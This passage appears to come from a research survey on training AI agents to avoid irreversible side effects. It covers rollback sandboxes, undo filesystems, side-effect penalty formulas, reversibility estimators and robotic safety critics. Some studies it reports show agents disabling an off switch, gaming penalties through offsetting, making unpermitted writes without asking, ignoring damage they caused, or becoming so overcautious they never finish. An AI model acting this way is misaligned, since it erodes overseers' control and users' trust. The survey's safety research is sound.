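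The file deletion in Ravi's episode is real, in the sense that the agent uses the same command as on a user's computer and the folder disappears from view in the same way. Payments, messages and leaks that reach outsiders can only be simulated, because a rollback can't undo the effects of real ones on other people. The trainer has to supply an imitation bank, imitation mailboxes and made-up passwords, and include them all in the snapshot. Zhou and colleagues exclude writable outside services from their guarantee, and Dong and colleagues point out that reversing a change in a remote database needs cooperation from the service that runs it. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) reports a similar limit for agents that operate web browsers. Its checks compare the environment before and after restoration, but they can't prove that the two states are identical when outside services are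 involved.

This is a difficulty for the proposal, because an agent can practise on real files but has to learn about most irreversible harms from imitations. The class also depends on who is trying to undo the damage, so deleting the recordings is R4 for the agent but R1 for the trainer.

The labels are also not yet reliable enough for setting penalties. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use. When Sufi later rated 148 of these tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the others were more severe than the draft. Many of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could repair it.

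### Undo without a trainer

Nobody can save the state of a physical robot and its table and restore it later. In early robot learning, a person had to set up the scene again after every attempt. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, tried to hand that job to the agent. They trained two policies in alternation, one to do the task and the other to return to the starting position. Before each action, the agent estimated how well the second policy could get back afterwards, written Q_reset(s, a) for state s and action a. In the simplest case, this is the probability of a successful return. If the estimate was below a threshold, the agent did not take the action and went back instead.

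In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm that pushed a puck needed half as many manual resets as one with ordinary training and eventually did as well. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many as with ordinary training and ran better, because it spent less time at the bottom after falling.

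This is a kind of learned caution, but the agent learns it by practicing how to undo things, which the mild-harm proposal usually doesn't have it do. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method, which the mild-harm proposal shares. The agent has to encounter a danger before it can learn to avoid it, and the method treats every manual reset as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block off the table or broken a wine glass.

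For coding agents, developers could skip the training and install undo where the agents do their real work. Zhong and colleagues argue for this using 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the actual incidents and demonstrated attacks whose outcome was known, the damage was permanent in 40%, took substantial effort to repair in 29% and was easy to repair in the rest. People tend to report serious accidents, so the share of permanent damage is probably lower in everyday use. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened. In 28 reports, the user's instructions had dropped out of the agent's context during a long session. Training has an advantage here, because a habit in the weights can't drop out of context the way a written rule in the prompt can.

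The file system YoloFS protects files in three ways. It holds all the agent's changes in a separate area until the user commits them, which the agent can't do itself. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens certain files, and the user's answer can become a rule for later.

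Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. One was a program for checking code style that also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten of the 11. With it, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, without being told to look for any. In the other three it accepted the changes. For example, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original, which the agent considered normal. The user could still have rejected these changes, because they were awaiting approval. On 112 routine file tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% against 98%) and needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

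The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to spot. Still, the result suggests that some apparent carelessness is a lack of information. A penalty could not have taught the agent to predict what an unreadable program would do to the disk, though it might have taught the agent to make a copy first. A list of changed files gave the agent the information it needed in most cases, without any training.

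In real use, undoing an agent's change can also erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had a second person add a paragraph, and then restored the original file. The new paragraph was lost every time. Merging the two versions saved it when the edits were in different places, but someone had to resolve edits to the same line by hand. This problem never arises in the sandbox, because a reset returns Ravi to the earlier state along with everything else.

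YoloFS also covers only files, so it could not have held back the web request that deleted PocketOS's database. And agents may come to rely on undo if it is always available.

In the disk-space job, YoloFS also can't free space while keeping the deletion reversible. It leaves the original recordings on the disk until the user commits the deletion, which frees the space and removes them for good. Before the commit, the agent or the user has to find out whether anyone still needs the recordings.

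## How damage becomes a penalty

In the disk-space episode, the grader subtracted 2 points for the lost interview recordings and nothing for the emptied package cache. The penalties differed only because the trainer had decided in advance which folder mattered. A real disk holds thousands of files, and an agent can also damage settings, running programs and other people's unfinished work, so no trainer can assign a penalty to every possible loss.

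*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the problem of side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task did not require. The paper also suggests there is reason to hope for a general solution, because side effects may be more alike from task to task than goals are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot do different work, but neither should knock over furniture. If the same holds for software, an agent that learns in one job to leave other people's files alone could apply the lesson in another, and the mild-harm proposal depends on this kind of transfer.

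The usual approach is to measure how much the agent has changed the world and to charge for the change. In the general form given by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and s_{t+1} is the resulting state. The trainer compares s_{t+1} with a baseline state, s′_{t+1}. The function d measures the deviation between the two, and β sets the penalty per unit of deviation.

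The charge has to leave room for changes that the task needs. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a strict ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette whatever it was worth. With a penalty, the agent breaks the eggs if the omelette is worth more than β times the deviation, and still walks around a vase that stands on the shortest path, because the detour costs almost nothing. (A trainer who prefers a limit to a price can use d as the cost in a constrained Markov decision process.)

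### What to compare with

The obvious baseline is the starting state. It works as long as the agent is the only thing that changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in gridworlds, simulated worlds of a few squares where the agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent's only task is to reach a goal square. Eating the sushi would change the starting state irreversibly, so the agent scores better if it takes the dish off the belt. They call this interference. An agent working on a shared disk would have the same reason to lock the report before Ravi could save a new draft.

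An inaction baseline avoids this. The trainer compares the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. Ravi saves his draft in both, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But the agent can now gain by undoing its own good work, a fault called offsetting. In another gridworld, a vase travels along a belt and breaks at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent's best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a coding agent assigned to stop a faulty program from overwriting a database could stop the program, collect the reward and start the program again.

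*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing in its most recent step but acted the same before it. The penalty applies to each change once, when it happens, and the agent gets no reward for putting the vase back.

The difficulty with stepwise inaction is delay. Suppose the agent schedules a cleanup job that will delete the recordings in an hour. Right after that action, the files are the same as if it had done nothing. An hour later the deletion would happen whether or not the agent acted in that step, so the penalty misses it again. The remedy is to let both versions of the world run on without further action and compare what becomes of them. Krakovna and colleagues replace the value V of a state with

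(1 − γ) · Σ γ^k · V(state after k idle steps),

summed over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where γ is a discount factor just below 1. The scheduled deletion then lowers the value at the moment of scheduling.

Their gridworld agents used a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if they had done nothing. For a coding agent, a trainer can approximate this with a sandbox that is easy to snapshot. The trainer copies the sandbox before an action, lets the agent act in only one of the two, and compares them later. The comparison is noisy if a language model plays Ravi, because he may act differently in each sandbox for reasons unrelated to the agent.

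Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where inaction at any moment leads to a crash. If the penalty is measured against that crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seat. Similarly, an agent can cause damage by stopping halfway through moving a database to a new server.

### Relative reachability

The other choice is how to measure the deviation. Krakovna and colleagues use reachability, which is whether, and how quickly, the agent can still get to a given state. The reachability of state y from state x is

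R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. If the agent is already there, N is 0 and R is 1. Each further step multiplies R by γ, and R is 0 if the agent can never get there. With γ set to 1, the speed no longer matters, and R is the highest probability of ever arriving.

A simple measure of deviation is the unreachability of the baseline, 1 − R(s_t; s′_t). Without discounting, it equals 1 for any change the agent cannot reverse, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Once the agent has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the others.

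Relative reachability is meant to register the size of the loss. It is the average drop in reachability over the whole set of states S:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

The sum runs over every state s. States that are harder to reach now than from the baseline add to the penalty, and states that are easier to reach don't reduce it.

In a third gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where it can still be moved. Neither push can be reversed exactly, because afterward the agent stands on the other side of the box. Unreachability therefore gives both pushes the same penalty, and the agent took the short, harmful path under all three baselines. Relative reachability gives the corner push a larger penalty, because it makes every state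 with the box elsewhere unreachable, and the agent took the longer path.

On a scale where 1 is the best score and 0 means the bad behavior, agents without any penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world, 0.98 in the vase world and 0 in the box world. So only the box world shows a penalty preventing harm. In the other two, badly designed penalties caused harm that an ordinary agent mostly avoids. Relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi world with the starting-state baseline, and its discounted version scored 0 in the vase world with the inaction baseline. With the stepwise inaction baseline, relative reachability did well in all three worlds. The conditions were favorable, though, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that did best on the true objective, which a trainer facing unknown side effects couldn't measure.

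### Three deleted files

Whether a repairable harm is penalized depends on discounting. If three files are lost from the user's disk, each loss can be measured as 1 − γ^N, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps the agent needs to get that file back.

| Deleted file | Steps to restore it | Cost with γ = 0.95 | Cost without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A package that one command downloads again | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
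| A chart that the agent can rebuild from raw data | 20 | 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64 | 0 |
| The only copy of an interview | Never | 1 | 1 |

With β = 2, the penalty is 0.1 points for deleting the package, 1.28 for the chart and 2 for the interview. If the agent gets 1 point for freeing the disk, it should delete packages freely and leave the chart alone.

Without discounting, the agent receives no penalty for the package or the chart. A penalty for irreversibility alone may suit a trainer who cares only about permanent losses, and in the vase world it also removed the incentive for offsetting. But it does not penalize harms that the agent could repair itself, so a trainer could not use those harms to teach caution. To penalize them, the trainer needs discounting, and according to Krakovna and colleagues' results, discounting requires the stepwise baseline.

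The discount factor γ determines how heavily mild harm is penalized. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for the chart is 0.18 instead of 0.64. Steps are only a rough measure of burden, because a one-step restore command that runs all night or costs the user money gets the same penalty as one that finishes immediately.

The trainer has to compute the penalty from the actions possible inside the episode, as if its own rollback did not exist. The rollback restores all three files at the end of the episode, whatever the agent could have done. If it counted as a way to recover a file, then without discounting the penalty for every loss would be zero. With discounting, and with the rollback treated as a single step that is always available, no penalty would exceed 0.05, and losing the interview would carry the same penalty as losing the package.

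Estimating reachability from logs can easily go wrong at resets. Krakovna and colleagues' agents treated one state as reachable from another whenever a chain of observed steps led to it. Under that rule, each log has to end when its episode ends. If it continues across the reset, it contains a step from the damaged disk to the intact one, and every lost file counts as recoverable.

Leaving out the rollback creates a different problem, because only the trainer can reverse most practice harms in the proposal. These harms now receive the full penalty of 1, the same as the loss of a company's production database. They are mild because little is lost, but 1 − γ^N does not measure how much is lost.

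The average over states in relative reachability is supposed to supply this, but it behaves oddly for files. Suppose a disk's state is just the set of irreplaceable files it still holds. Losing one file puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. A second loss removes half of the rest, for a penalty of 0.25, and the tenth adds only about 0.001. An agent that has already had an accident would face almost no penalty for further damage.

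If the penalty has one target per file, "this file is in place", every lost file is penalized equally, and the trainer can then give important files more weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of representative states and weights learned from human feedback. The smaller set is necessary anyway, because their exact method compares all pairs of states, and thirty files that are each present or absent already make about a billion states.

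*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a later paper from the same line of work, uses tasks instead of states. The agent earns an extra reward for remaining able to do tasks that someone may later ask of it. In the disk-space episode, Ravi's request for a quotation is such a task, and the agent can no longer do it because it deleted the recordings. The trainer still has to choose which future tasks to include, and the paper lists that choice as an open question.

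### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's own method, attainable utility preservation, also measures what the agent could still achieve. The trainer picks a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function R_i. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total discounted reward that the agent could collect under goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal as well as possible afterward. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

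PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the agent trains on

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so the penalty is roughly a share of everything the agent could have achieved. λ has the same role as β. The agent never has to reach the auxiliary goals.

The goals don't have to resemble what the trainer cares about, because paint on a factory floor interferes with many goals, and damaged equipment interferes with nearly any goal that requires it. Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random, and in a gridworld much like the box world, five were enough to keep the crate out of the corner.

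The vertical bars in the formula mean that it penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. This covers a case that relative reachability misses. If someone is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch makes the agent more able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counts only losses wouldn't penalize this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains also penalizes improvements. Installing a useful program on the user's computer would count as a side effect.

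Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five gridworlds. An agent without a penalty pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch, but it passed the tests for offsetting and interference. Relative reachability, tested with the plain inaction baseline, failed the off-switch and offsetting tests. Attainable utility preservation passed all five. The researchers attribute the difference to the stepwise baseline and the absolute value, and they expect that relative reachability would also pass if it used both. The version that passed all five tests looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, while the version without such a model still disabled the off switch.

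The penalty also made the agent overcautious. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can pursue no auxiliary goal, so the penalty for finishing equals the full scale. Finishing is then worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

A later result connects this method to the three files. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that if the agent can get from one state to another and back, in at most k steps each way, then no goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ in value between the two by more than

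(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.95, this gives 1 for the package, about 12.8 for the chart, and a limit of 20 for the interviews, which is the most any goal can be worth. Dividing by 20 gives the same 0.05, 0.64 and 1. These values are upper bounds, however. If none of the auxiliary goals involves the interviews, deleting them may add no penalty.

### SafeLife

A gridworld has dozens of states and usually one possible side effect. Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a large grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbors are alive, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent moves through the grid and earns rewards for building patterns of gray cells or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect the reward, but a hidden score measures how far the green patterns end up from where they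 would have been without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that reachability and attainable-utility penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in a world this large.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried the latter a year later with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then learned to pursue this goal before training on the real task with the penalty. They compared this agent with one trained on the task reward alone using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

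| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Agents trained with a plain penalty for every changed cell caused fewer side effects than those trained with attainable utility preservation on two of the four tasks. But they usually earned less reward, because the penalty was the same for moving a crate that the agent could move back as for making a permanent change. On the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing, because the world kept changing whatever it did.

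Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain why their method worked. A single auxiliary goal worked well, but using four or eight didn't help as it had in the gridworlds. In one series of tests, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and above 0.5 the agent stopped moving. The main experiments tested agents in the same worlds they had trained in. When every episode used a new world, side effects increased but stayed below PPO's.

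SafeLife supports the step of the mild-harm proposal that turns damage into a number. It shows that a formula can reduce side effects nobody has listed, in a world with billions of states, without necessarily interfering with the task. The agents were small networks that learned everything from scratch, and there were no larger harms for them to generalize to.

A review of the field, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021), called the early results promising for some kinds of side effects but the main design problems unsolved. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the formula outside gridworlds. It keeps the sum of absolute differences but replaces the Q_i with scores from weaker overseers, such as small language models, and raises or lowers the weight after each observed outcome.

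### Guessing which state came first

All these measures depend on knowing how to get from one state to another. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* notes that this takes a working knowledge of the environment, which an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does not have. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues introduce a way to estimate reversibility from recordings of past attempts.

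One method trains a neural network to guess which of two states from the same attempt came first. If a vase is whole in one state and broken in the other, the guess is easy, because broken vases don't mend. If a door is open in one and closed in the other, the network can do no better than chance, because both orders are common. So the easier the order is to guess, the more likely it is that the step between the states is irreversible. Nobody has to label the examples, because the recording shows which state came first.

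For a step from state x to state y, the network estimates

p(x, y) = (times x came before y) / (times x and y occurred in the same attempt, in either order),

counting only pairs that lie within a fixed number of steps of each other. A value near 1 suggests that the step can't be reversed, and a value near 0.5 that it can. If an action can lead to several states, the method averages over them. When the result passes a threshold, the agent receives a penalty in one version of the method. In the other, the action is rejected and the agent picks a different one.

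In simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or crossing a lawn without ruining the grass, this produced agents that never failed or left no side effects, even without access to the task's reward. Grinsztajn and colleagues also used it in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a box in a corner is usually stuck for good. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a related classifier that predicts whether the agent's current state is irreversible.

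On the user's disk, the method would get the clear cases right. Within an episode, the interviews are always there first and missing later, so p is 1. Agents empty the package cache and fill it again whenever they install something, so its p is closer to 0.5. But the recordings show only what past agents did. If no agent ever rebuilt the chart, its p is also 1, and its deletion looks as permanent as that of the interviews. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, make this criticism, and they also object to the fixed window and to a single threshold for every situation. (Their alternative, rollback-augmented Q-learning, counts how often the agent actually gets back.)

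Finishing a report also looks irreversible, because an unfinished report always comes before a finished one. On a computer, clocks and growing log files reveal the order too, and a network that receives them as input may rate every step irreversible, so the trainer would have to hide them. Resets cause the opposite error. If one of the two states can come from before a rollback and the other from after it, the interviews seem to come back, and p falls toward 0.5.

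Even when the threshold works, it has the same gap as undiscounted reachability. It doesn't penalize a harm that agents routinely repair, because its p is near 0.5.

### Penalties for language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) says that research on language-model agents has mostly treated side effects as something to test for after training. Some of these tests would also work as penalties, and they don't need a model of reachability.

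One way to avoid listing bad outcomes is to list what the agent may change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks with e-mail, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a set A of permitted writes, which are actions that change something. A program collects the set W of writes that the agent made, and the damage is

W \ A,

that is, every write in W that is not in A. At PocketOS, a trainer who had permitted changes to the staging credential and nothing else would have caught the deleted volume without ever having thought of volumes.

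Eleven models made an unpermitted write in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The share was 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, all of which would have passed a grader that checked only the goal. Many of the unpermitted writes came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "the Q3 Plan email" when there are two. A is empty for these tasks because the agent should ask first. Although their instructions required this, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of these runs. On the clear tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unpermitted write.

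The request to free 10 gigabytes is harder to score this way, because the user hasn't said which files the agent may delete. The set W \ A also doesn't measure severity, since an unwanted comment on a ticket and a wiped database each count as one write. A trainer could weight each unpermitted write by how hard it is to undo, using a measure such as 1 − γ^N, but would then need that measure for every tool.

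Kovalenko and Redchych have each tool carry a label for what it does: only compute, read, write in a way that someone can correct later, or act destructively. Whether a tool counts as destructive depends on its consequences, so sending an e-mail is destructive even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. A program then replays the agent's actions and marks every destructive one that the user didn't confirm. In their main test, a small model made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends before training. Teaching the model to suppress the marked mistakes added nothing to what it had already learned from good examples, although this was not reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts.

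*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) grades actions more finely. For each tool, a person records which other tool undoes it and what is lost in undoing it. An action with an exact inverse scores close to 1, one that can only be compensated for scores less, and one that uses something up or reaches outsiders scores 0. A chain of undo steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. These scores depend on human judgment, as do the recovery classes on which Waghmare and Sufi's two sets of ratings often disagreed.

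Kang and colleagues used the score to block any change that scored below 0.8, not to train the agent. In simulated airline customer service, four of six models then completed their tasks better, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two strongest models did worse. In online retail, five of the six did worse. An airline agent sometimes has to make a booking that nobody can fully reverse, and a fixed threshold blocks any booking that scores too low, even when the customer has asked for it. An agent trained with a penalty can learn to weigh the irreversibility against the customer's request, if the trainer has chosen the penalty's weight well.

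## Robots and simulated agents that learned from mild harm

A robot learning to avoid obstacles needs some collisions to learn what causes them, but a fast collision may wreck it. This is a physical version of the problem behind the mild-harm proposal. Robotics researchers can't restore a broken rotor from a snapshot, so they have looked for accidents whose damage is cheap to repair. Their experiments are the closest to the proposal outside language models. In most of them, though, some of the robot's caution comes from a formula or a second controller that the researchers added.

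### Slow collisions before fast ones

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained a quadrotor (a small drone with four rotors) and a one-tenth-scale car to get past an obstacle using a single camera. A neural network uses the current image and a planned series of movements to predict whether the plan will end in a collision. The researchers trained the network on the robot's own runs, cut into short pieces and labeled by whether a collision happened.

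Such a network can be confidently wrong about a scene unlike any in its data. The researchers therefore trained several networks, each on a different random resampling of the same runs, a technique called bootstrapping. Where the robot has plenty of experience, the networks agree. In unfamiliar scenes they tend to disagree. (Randomly switching off parts of each network, known as dropout, adds more variation at little cost.) The cautious estimate of the collision probability is

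P = L(m + λ · σ), with L(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)),

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the networks' raw outputs, and λ sets how much disagreement counts. The cost of a plan is then

task cost + P · c · speed²,

with c a fixed weight. If m is −3, λ is 2 and the networks nearly agree, with σ at 0.2, P is 7%. If σ is 2, P is 73%, so the expected cost of a collision at a given speed is about ten times higher. Halving the speed cuts that cost to a quarter, so the robot slows down. It then has its collisions gently, the new data reduce the disagreement, and the robot speeds up.

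In simulation, a quadrotor that ignored uncertainty came close to its target speed of 0.5 meters per second but had fast collisions on the way. Accounting for uncertainty made the collisions slower, although a large λ also slowed learning and kept the quadrotor below its target speed. The researchers replaced σ with a constant to check that the robot was not just moving slowly everywhere. Small constants did not make training safer, and a large one made it safer but badly hurt performance.

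They also tried raising c, the penalty for a collision, while ignoring uncertainty. This did not reduce collisions, probably because c is multiplied by P, so even a large penalty has little effect when the network wrongly estimates P to be near zero. This is a further difficulty with very large penalties, which do little to deter an agent that doesn't recognize a danger.

The real quadrotor also had far fewer collisions when it accounted for uncertainty, but it flew more slowly at the end of training. In many of the recorded collisions, a human pilot had taken over to prevent an imminent crash, and the algorithm counted the takeover as a collision. The car actually collided at full speed, and switches on its bumper registered the impacts. Over about 15 minutes of driving per experiment, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 meters per second when it accounted for uncertainty. That figure comes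 from two experiments with each version.

The cost function included speed², so the robots did not have to learn from experience that fast collisions are worse than slow ones. They learned where collisions happen, and the formula extended that lesson to more serious collisions. Nobody has an equally simple formula for files and databases, so an agent that has lost only unimportant folders has no similar way to measure how serious the next deletion would be.

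### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

The same year, in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) let a drone crash freely instead of trying to keep collisions rare. They used a cheap hobby drone with a protective hull that was easy to replace. The drone took off, flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and repeated the process. It crashed 11,500 times in 40 hours of flying across 20 indoor environments.

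The researchers labeled the first images of each flight as safe to fly toward and the last ones before impact as unsafe, and discarded those in between. A network learned to tell the two apart, and the drone received no penalty for crashing. To steer, the drone ran the network on the left part, the right part and the whole of its camera image, and turned toward the side with the better score. When even the view straight ahead scored badly, it stopped and turned until the way was clear.

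The table gives the average distance flown before a collision, over five flights in each place. The depth-based drone used a network that estimates how far away things are, and the human pilots saw only the drone's camera image.

| Place | Seen in training | Depth-based | Trained on crashes | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office floor | Yes | 14.0 m | 54.0 m | 99.9 m |
| Building entrance | Yes | 13.4 m | 42.3 m | 119.6 m |
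| Corridor with glass door | No | 3.1 m | 27.9 m | 84.0 m |
| Hall with right-angle turns | No | 11.6 m | 22.4 m | 70.6 m |
| Narrow hallway | No | 24.9 m | 115.2 m | 95.7 m |
| Same hallway with chairs | No | 25.5 m | 86.9 m | 69.3 m |

A flight also ended if the drone circled on the spot, so it could not get a good score by staying in place. The depth-based drone did worst near glass, which looks like open space to it. The other drone had hit glass in training, and Gandhi and colleagues suspect it had learned to recognize glass by some visual sign.

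This is good evidence that thousands of minor accidents can teach a machine to avoid the same kind of accident in new places. It is weaker evidence about penalties, because the drone learned from labeled images and a fixed steering rule turned its predictions into movement.

### Safety critics

Later researchers separated the knowledge of danger from the task. A safety critic is a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a failure, now or later. Let c be 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to satisfy

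Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an action that is certain to end in a failure three steps later has a risk of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The critic can therefore raise the alarm before anything has broken. It resembles the estimate that Eysenbach and colleagues used to decide when a robot should turn back, but it predicts failure where theirs predicted a successful return.

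In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a critic in two stages. In the first, a simulated agent practiced an easy task in which failures were acceptable. In the second, the agent learned a harder task while the critic blocked any action whose estimated risk was above a threshold. If every action the agent considered was too risky, it took the least risky one.

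A four-legged robot that had practiced at 0.3 meters per second fell in about 5% of attempts while learning to run at 0.4, and about three times as often without a critic. In a small navigation world with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell into the lava in 1% of attempts. It took the long way around the pits when the critic's threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2. A robot hand learning to turn a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but turned it less well than a hand without a critic. Srinivasan and colleagues call the hand overly cautious.

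They also point out that early accidents can teach the wrong lesson. At the start of training the agent acts almost at random, so even a careful move often comes just before a reckless one. A critic that learns from all this data rates the careful move as dangerous too. Their remedy is to train the critic on attempts in which it was already blocking risky actions, so that careful moves are followed by other careful moves. Coding agents could have the same problem if a trainer stages accidents so often that checking a folder is usually followed by losing it.

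### A second policy that takes over

Blocking an action leaves the robot where it is, which may also be dangerous. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses two trained policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize the task reward. When the critic rates its proposed action as too risky, a recovery policy takes over and steers the robot toward safety.

The critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded violations, such as a simulated arm being steered into a stack of blocks. The researchers recorded 20,000 steps for the block task, but 1,000 were enough for good results. Without any recordings, the method did much worse. Continuing to update the two components during the task mattered less, so most of the useful information about danger came from the staged violations.

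"Recovery RL" compared its method with five others that trained a single policy for both task and safety, including one that subtracted a fixed penalty for each violation, as the mild-harm proposal would. Each method's score was its number of successes divided by its number of violations, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to reach a point without touching nearby obstacles, it scored three times higher. The single-policy methods often completed the task about as many times, but with many more violations, and those that used a penalty were sensitive to its size.

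When the recovery policy steps in, the task policy's training data pair its reckless proposal with the safe result that followed. Without this relabeling, the robot rarely completed the task, because the task policy could not connect its proposals with their outcomes. But the relabeling also means that a reckless proposal only delays the task, provided the critic detects it. Training therefore does little to make the task policy itself cautious, even though the whole system is, and the policy might well topple the blocks if someone switched the critic off.

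When violations happened, the recovery policy had usually already taken over. The critic had detected the danger, but the robot couldn't get out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot could call a human at that point.

### From sandbox to a place where failure matters

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) came closest to the proposal's division between a sandbox and real use, although its "real" environments were also simulated. An agent first trained on many versions of a task, such as driving cars of different widths around a corner. It learned a set of models that predict what an action will do and whether it will lead to a catastrophe, which for the car meant touching the edge of the road. The agent then moved to a target environment, such as one where the car had an unfamiliar width, and there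 a catastrophe ended the attempt.

Only there did the agent become cautious. Its planner gave each series of actions A the score

R(A) − λ · g(A),

where R(A) is the predicted reward and g(A) adds up, over the planned steps, the share of models that predict a catastrophe. An unfamiliar car makes the models disagree, and if only some of them foresee a collision, the plan still loses points.

The widest car in training measured 0.1 units. When the car was 0.2 units wide, only the agent with this penalty managed the turn, by driving slowly and swinging wide. With cars like those in training, it did slightly worse than an agent without the penalty. In a pole-balancing task, the agents trained with poles up to 0.8 units long. With poles of 1.5 units or more, nearly every method failed in nearly every attempt, although the cautious agents kept the pole up for longer.

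Zhang and colleagues also ran the cautious and ordinary planners with the same model weights, and the ordinary one clipped the corner. The agent had learned in the sandbox what a collision looks like, but it drove carefully only because the researchers had added g(A) to the score. A language-model agent usually has no separate planner with a λ to increase, so if its training gives it the knowledge without the caution, a developer can't add the caution as easily.

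### Corrections in 2026

Robotics researchers have kept the critic and the recovery policy, and much of the recent work corrects the critic. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) steered a real robot arm into failures by remote control, which took 10 to 20 minutes per task. The arm then practiced pushing a fragile object around a wall, pushing another past a moving flower, and kicking a ball. Failures that needed human help fell by 73.1% on average compared with the same training without a critic or recovery policy, and performance rose by 11.3%.

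Their critic predicts the next few steps one at a time, whereas Recovery RL's critic estimates all future risk as a single number. When they used Recovery RL's critic in their system, failures rose in all four simulated tasks. The smallest increase was 14%, and failures rose by 92% in a soccer task with a rolling ball.

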